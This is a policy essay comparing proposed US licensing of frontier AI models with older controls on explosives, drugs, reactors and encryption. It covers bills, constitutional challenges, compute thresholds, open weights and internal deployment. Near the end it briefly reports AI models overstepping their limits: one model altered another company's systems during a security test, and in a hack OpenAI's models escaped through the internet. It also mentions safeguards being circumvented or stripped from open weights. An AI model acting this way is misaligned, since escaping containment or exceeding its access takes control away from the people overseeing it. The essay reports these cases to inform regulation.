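*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues for private auditors because nobody has yet invented the necessary tests, so the government cannot simply fund and run them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also prefers to draw on the industry's specialists and have the Commerce Department step in only when danger is imminent.

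But Commerce still needs experts under this arrangement to judge whether an auditor's methods are sound and whether a danger is imminent. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a rule requiring approval before release is only as effective as the agency's staff and tools allow. A short-staffed agency might approve everything or delay everything.

The FRONTIER Act does little to provide that staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line among the definitions establishes the Under Secretary. That official would have 180 days to write the rules for safety frameworks, auditor licensing, and what counts as a substantial change to a model. The only fees in the July text would fund the register of developers, whereas the NRC charges reactor applicants for staff hours. The SAFE draft would require even more from the government, because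 its evaluators would work inside every major company at once. These costs are small beside what the companies spend on training, so money seems a less serious obstacle than finding experts willing to leave those companies.

### Delay and foreign competition

Opponents of licensing can point to nuclear reactors, for which a construction permit alone takes well over a year. None of the AI bills proposes a process that slow. The review in Gottheimer's bill would take at most 60 days. If the NSA missed that deadline, the developer could go ahead and the model would reach the public unexamined, so developers would have an incentive to submit models when the agency was busiest.

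Supporters of regulation see delay in the law itself as the more serious problem. Most of the SAFE draft would take effect after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait", though the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. The July FRONTIER text would be about as slow. Commerce would have six months to write its rules for auditors, and the largest developers would not need to hire an auditor until a year after the first licensed one was ready to work. Amodei's proposed waiting period would start sooner if companies copied Anthropic, which now bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on its successors for 14 days, except for safety research.

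Trump regards AI as vital to global competition and to the stock market, and the usual objection is that China would not wait. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and he described Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model as "very substantial". A 60-day review would therefore use up between a sixth and a third of the lead. But a fixed review before release would delay every model by the same two months, so the lead would shrink only once, and companies could keep using their newest models in research during the review. Requiring a pause before a model can be used to help build the next one would reduce the lead more, because the delays would add up with every generation.

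China also makes companies wait for officials to accept their filings before they launch a public service, though its tests mostly cover the content a model might produce. American rules would cover a Chinese company that sold access to a model in the United States, but they could do little about a model whose weights anyone can download from abroad. Critics are therefore right that a licence for American developers would not keep every dangerous model away from Americans. The licence would still cover the most capable models as long as American companies are ahead.

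### The constitutional objections

No American court has ruled on a licence for AI models. The closest case concerned encryption. In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish certain encryption software in a form that foreigners could obtain. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel found the licensing rules an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they ruled.

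A developer that wanted to publish its model's weights could make the same argument. The government would reply that it was regulating what the model can do. Another appeals court accepted similar reasoning in 2001, when it upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs. This reply is most convincing for a model that can break into computers by itself, and much weaker if officials refuse approval because of what a model tells people. That is one reason American bills concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

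Procedure matters too. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a state could require advance approval only if the censor decided quickly, bore the burden of proof and went promptly to court. Gottheimer's deadlines would meet the first condition. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on Commerce at the hearing but blocks most court review until a final order, so a company could go 45 days without access to a judge. Companies could still go to court earlier to argue that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional.

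Another objection is that Congress cannot give government power to private firms. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and their miners fix hours and wages for the rest of the industry. This objection looks weak against the FRONTIER Act, because its auditors would recommend changes and report dangers, but only the Commerce Secretary could stop a model. A law that made an auditor's approval final would be easier to challenge on this ground.

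States also may not burden trade between states too heavily. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, partly on that ground. California officials have nonetheless recommended that the state be able to order emergency shutdowns, put the major companies under continuous outside evaluation, and cap the computing power they use for AI that does AI research. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, expects a court challenge to be a bigger threat to these proposals than Congress. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to pursue the proposals.

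## How well do the older systems fit AI?

Writers on AI policy often compare AI with nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many reject copying a nuclear institution whole. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, examine failed plans, or point to the radical proposals of the 1940s to make their own seem less outlandish. Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ. But the review included only works that drew lessons from nuclear history, so writers who found none were unlikely to appear in it.

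In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and argues that the right model depends on how AI develops. Nuclear controls would suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that officials can monitor. Private governance by consensus, as used for the internet, would suit AI that poses little risk. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, the rules that geneticists developed for themselves may be a better guide.

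As of late 2026, a frontier AI model is very expensive to train, but anyone can download a slightly older one. No single precedent covers both cases. In 1933, League of Nations officials compared arms and drugs feature by feature, and the same method works for AI.

| | Explosives | Narcotic drugs | Reactors | Frontier AI in America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials count | Kilograms in each building | Kilograms made, used and shipped | Individual plants | Training operations, revenue, spending |
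| What they can watch | Works, stock and sales records | Factories, raw materials, border permits | Large sites and their fuel | Data centres and chips |
| What the rules cover | Firm, site, product and transfer | Factory, dealer and shipment | Plant and operators | Developer and model |
| When control starts | Before manufacture | Before manufacture | Before construction | When training begins, but without permission |
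| What the state wants | Safety and security | Enough medicine and no leakage | Power and safety | Safety, supply and a lead over rivals |

### What can officials count?

The quantities recorded on older licences and returns measured danger fairly well, because a gram of morphine is the same in any factory and a shed with more dynamite in it is more dangerous. AI laws count the operations used to train a model, which measure danger only indirectly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, so they need an earlier signal. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), computing power was a good signal for several years, because larger training runs improved models by roughly predictable amounts and used chips and electricity that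 regulators could track.

Training compute has become a less reliable signal of a model's capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. It was almost certainly below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that the count is ambiguous. If a developer's final run uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and earlier attempts that crashed used another 0.3 × 10²⁶, whether the model exceeds the threshold depends on whether the law counts the crashed attempts. Lawmakers could settle that, but they would then have to settle the same question for the computing power used to produce artificial training data, and for each new technique.

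A model can also become more capable after training, whereas customers can't make dynamite stronger by finding new ways to use it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind staff, describes three ways this can happen. Users can give the model more computing power to think with, connect it to better tools, or combine it with restricted data. Google's Big Sleep, for example, joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability.

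Officials must test what a model can do, but there is no agreed pass mark. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts AI with aviation, where experts settled on an acceptable failure rate of one in a billion. No major jurisdiction has set a comparable figure for high-risk AI, and many of its uses have no accident record to derive one from. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that people disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about what a clinical trial should. Reactor regulators also have few accidents to study, but they can calculate from a design how hot the core will get if a pump fails, whereas AI developers cannot yet predict a model's behaviour from its design in this way.

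### What can they detect?

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that frontier AI lacks the features that made older controls work. Koonin, a former science chief at the US Energy Department, ranks technologies by how easily outsiders can detect them. Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants or reactors, which satellites can see, and materials that inspectors can weigh. Biological weapons need much less, but DNA suppliers can notice a suspicious order, and large trials need animals or people. AI is the hardest to detect. From the outside, training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks like running a weather forecast, and the owner can copy the trained model in seconds.

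This is convincing for a model of that size, but much less so for the largest ones. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a leading training run could need five gigawatts of electricity, about the demand of a city of a million people. Many steps in the AI supply chain are carried out by only one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. These figures are based on the assumption that progress will continue to depend on scale, and Belfield accepts that the proposals make much less sense if it does not.

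American officials can find OpenAI without satellites, so detection matters mainly for foreign programmes, smaller developers and secret training runs by known companies. The experts who advised the League in 1932 thought that supervising the whole chemical industry was impossible, but governments later set up an imperfect system for doing so that still operates. Koonin's recommendations allow for something similar. He wants American developers to give a government body confidential access to their test results and incident records, and he supports narrow treaties on uses such as designing biological weapons.

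### Should the rules cover the developer or the model?

British explosives law has separate requirements for the firm, the site, the product and the transfer. The debate over AI has mostly been about the firm and the product. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover firms. Their sample wording would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

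AI developers resemble banks more than drug makers in one respect. A medicine already on sale does not usually become more dangerous when its manufacturer makes a mistake. A bank's products can, and so can a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because attackers keep finding new ways to trick it and its developer has to keep responding. Some dangers do not come from a model at all, since a spy might steal a training method or an employee might sabotage a safety system. Two models can also be more dangerous together than separately, if one is a skilled agent that lacks useful knowledge of pathogens and the other is a weaker model that has it.

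If the rules applied only once a model showed a dangerous ability, developers would have a reason not to look for one. Regulating the firm avoids this. Nobody would need to define a "new model" either, because the developer would report at regular intervals on everything it was training, storing or using, and again before any decision likely to add substantially to its models' abilities or risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not say how strict the rules should be, but give a range from disclosure to the kind of supervision that nuclear plants receive.

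A company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. The reply to this objection is persuasive, since courts and regulators already know how to treat linked companies as one, and there are few firms to watch. Koonin's objection to bank-style supervision is harder to answer. Banks submit to examiners because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company could move abroad or publish its model. As a substitute for the charter, Belfield suggests letting a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepts regulation. That would give the government leverage over anyone training frontier models for as long as the best chips remain scarce.

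Goemans and colleagues also doubt that rules for firms are enough. They warn that licences for developers can favour established companies and turn into box-ticking, and that such rules do little about models that people have already downloaded. Such rules can also miss a developer like Wexcombe, the invented example. If it spread its $2 billion evenly over three years, it spent about $670 million a year and would escape Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule while training a model three times over California's threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, similarly complains that definitions of frontier models can put two models with identical abilities under different rules.

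Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer if that happens. This concession matters more now than when they made it in July 2025. According to The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, China's best models are only months behind America's, and most of them are free to download.

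Lawmakers seldom had to choose between these targets when they wrote the older laws. A workable AI law could put continuing duties on the developer, require tests of particular models, and set a separate rule for publishing weights. California's law already combines the two kinds of trigger.

### When should control begin?

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) identifies three points at which the state could require approval: before training, before a developer publishes the weights, and before it lets customers use the model over the internet. It draws on the regulation of aviation, medicine and nuclear power. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then separately approves the manufacture of copies. The second step would add little for AI, since every copy of a model is the same. Drug regulation fits AI better, because the Food and Drug Administration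 controls development in stages and a company must justify each one.

Belfield would start by requiring a risk assessment before the largest training runs and might later require permission. Before training, officials could judge whether the developer could prevent theft, how often it would test the model during training, and what test result would make it stop. They could not judge the model itself until it was finished, so that decision would come after the company had spent its money. The NRC will face the same difficulty at Kemmerer if it has doubts about the completed reactor.

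An approval also goes out of date as people find new ways to use the model. Reactor licensing handles this better than drug or explosives approval does, because a plant needs a licence amendment for important changes and must report faults throughout its life. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends following aviation in separating incident reports from legal liability and having an independent authority investigate, so that people can report mistakes without the reports being used against them in court. This looks like one of the easiest practices to borrow, since it does not depend on measuring a model's abilities.

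### Who has the expertise?

In the older trades, people outside the manufacturer could usually check its work. The War Office had its own chemists, and biologists could repeat one another's experiments on recombinant DNA. But an outside AI researcher cannot repeat a test on an unreleased model without the developer's help. The proposals in Hatz's review often have private auditors examine a company's management and security while public bodies test the models where safety matters most.

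Vermeer thinks geneticists were able to pause their own research in the 1970s because they were a small group who agreed about the risks. That agreement did not last as the field grew. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies, which he had created in violation of his country's regulations. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it. A 2023 open letter asked AI companies to pause, and even many of its signatories ignored it.

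Having experts inside the firm is not enough if managers prefer not to hear from them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that civil reactors are a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons, because both AI developers and power companies run useful systems that could fail disastrously. They cite research which found that Japan's nuclear industry, before Fukushima, followed formal procedures while practising "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes the usual remedy of putting a person with something to lose at a fixed point in the process, such as the pharmacist between a prescription and a patient. It also notes that such checks can fail, as when a captain at Tenerife airport did not listen to his co-pilot.

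### What do governments want?

Narcotics control worked partly because governments could estimate how much morphine the sick needed and treat the rest as surplus, but nobody can say how much AI is enough. Koonin argues that no government could maintain a limit on AI for long, because doctors, farmers and teachers would resist it as well as AI companies. He also expects countries to obey international rules only while doing so requires little sacrifice. The arms negotiations of the 1930s support this view, but the drug treaties show that countries will make real sacrifices when the regulated trade matters less to their power.

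Governments sometimes regulate a technology before a disaster forces them to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that the United States began requiring approval for drugs after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, but that aviation industry leaders backed compulsory federal certification in 1926 because they thought flying could not reach its full commercial potential without it.

In June 2026 the American government used an arms-trade tool on an AI model for the first time. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to its two strongest models, citing a possible way around their cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The department later reversed its decision.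 The Economist concluded that America had begun to license AI releases and was apparently making up the rules as it went along.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the episode pushed customers towards Chinese models. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released a free model the next day and advertised it as available across borders. Z.ai must have trained the model long before the order, so the order can only have affected the timing and the advertising. Their broader point, that foreign customers now have a reason to avoid depending on American suppliers, is more plausible. The order also applied to foreign nationals in the United States. They estimate that as much as 70% of the technical staff at leading AI companies was born abroad, though that figure includes people who have become American citizens.

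China has mixed its aims too. More than 700 large models had completed its compulsory filing by the end of 2025, and its developers still nearly kept pace with American ones. But to build up China's own chipmakers, officials discouraged these developers from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which were better than the Chinese chips available. A government that controls a technology for safety, supply and advantage at once will sometimes sacrifice safety to the other two, as the US War Department did when it encouraged arms firms to sell modern weapons abroad.

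### A model that anyone can copy

Every quarry that buys Tarnside's cartridges needs its own approval, and a cartridge explodes only once. But a developer that publishes a model's weights supplies everyone at once. HSE can revoke a licence and make Tarnside move its stock, but nobody can recall a file from thousands of private computers, so the state's one good opportunity to intervene is before publication.

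MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the federal government's voluntary review of new AI models seems to exclude those with open weights. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor. MacCarthy finds it absurd that the successor should face a lighter review when publishing its weights will let more people copy it.

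Reviewers would have to hold open models to a different test, however. Leicht's *Locked Down* reports that officials accepted the release of Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic demonstrated its classifiers, which detect dangerous requests so that the model refuses them. Anyone with a model's weights can remove such safeguards. An open model would therefore have to be safe without them, and many useful models will not be.

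MacCarthy answers that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, and that many governments have banned guns despite the objection that outlaws would keep theirs. A ban could also reach websites that host the weights and cloud companies that rent out computers. It would probably stop casual users and respectable businesses. But a criminal has one fewer gun after police seize one, whereas an attacker with one hidden copy of a model can make more. MacCarthy's other comparison, with child abuse images, is closer, because laws against those images make it harder and riskier to look for a copy even though they do not remove every one.

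The American export rules on encryption in the 1990s are a discouraging precedent. Vermeer describes how determined foreigners obtained strong encryption despite the rules, and there is some evidence that American software firms lost sales to foreign ones. Some products included deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption, and in 2023 researchers found flaws linked to this practice in a radio standard that emergency services use. Vermeer warns against any plan that depends heavily on stopping the spread of software or model weights.

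The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* suggests that free models may now trail the leading closed ones by only a few quarters. If so, a licence for American developers would hold back a dangerous ability for roughly that long, and its value would depend on what others did with the time. Koonin favours screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that a supplier can refuse to make a dangerous virus. This is an ordinary control on the sale of physical goods, like the approval a quarry needs to buy explosives, and it works whichever model designed the virus, even one that is already public.

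### A powerful model that stays inside the company

Stricter rules on release give developers another reason to keep their best models in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a company's internal use of AI shapes everything it later sells, because its strongest models help design the next ones. Rules that apply only once a product is sold don't cover this internal use.

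In other industries, regulation begins before a product is sold. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) examines how American regulators treat dangerous pathogens, chemicals and pesticides that are not yet on the market. The NRC and the FAA also regulate reactors and aircraft that exist only for testing.

| Product | What its maker needs first | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Test reactor | An NRC licence, though the law calls for the minimum regulation that safety and security allow | The conditions in the licence |
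| Experimental aircraft | A special FAA certificate | An assigned flight area at first, and no paying passengers |
| Dangerous pathogen, such as Ebola virus | Registration with the health department, after a security check and with security, biosafety and emergency plans | Only registered holders may possess it |
| New chemical, for research | A review of known health risks, and a warning to everyone exposed | Only the small quantities that research needs |
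| New chemical, for trial sale | The EPA's agreement that the trial poses no unreasonable risk | A maximum quantity and number of people |
| New pesticide, for field tests | An EPA permit, based on earlier toxicity tests | The conditions in the permit |

The rule for pathogens fits internal AI best because it applies to possession. A laboratory that never intends to sell anything still has to show that it can keep Ebola virus from escaping or being stolen. But the health department publishes a list of the organisms it controls, and a laboratory generally knows which ones it has. No such list exists for AI models, and a developer may not know that its model would belong on one until training is well advanced. Officials would have to screen models first by training compute and then by the developer's own tests.

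The research exemption for chemicals would be a poor template for AI. It is based on the assumption that a small amount in a laboratory can do little harm, whereas research is one of the riskiest uses of a frontier model. If a developer gives a model access to its code, its security systems and the training of the next model, any fault in the model could affect much of the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps* warns that current AI rules do not clearly separate exempt "research" from regulated "deployment", which could let working internal systems escape regulation entirely.

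Some of the limits in the table would transfer easily to AI. Wexcombe could tell officials how many staff may use an unreleased model, which systems the model can reach and who can switch it off, much as a chemical maker declares how many people a trial will expose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes reports on a model's abilities, uses, safeguards and management, and suggests that developers could use them for the confidential summaries that California and New York require.

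An assigned flight area is harder to reproduce for AI. A test pilot can see the boundary, and an aircraft that crosses it can't be copied the way a model can. In the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's models got out through the internet. A permit for internal use would therefore have to cover the system that contains the model as well as the model itself, and inspectors would need to test that system by trying to break out of it.
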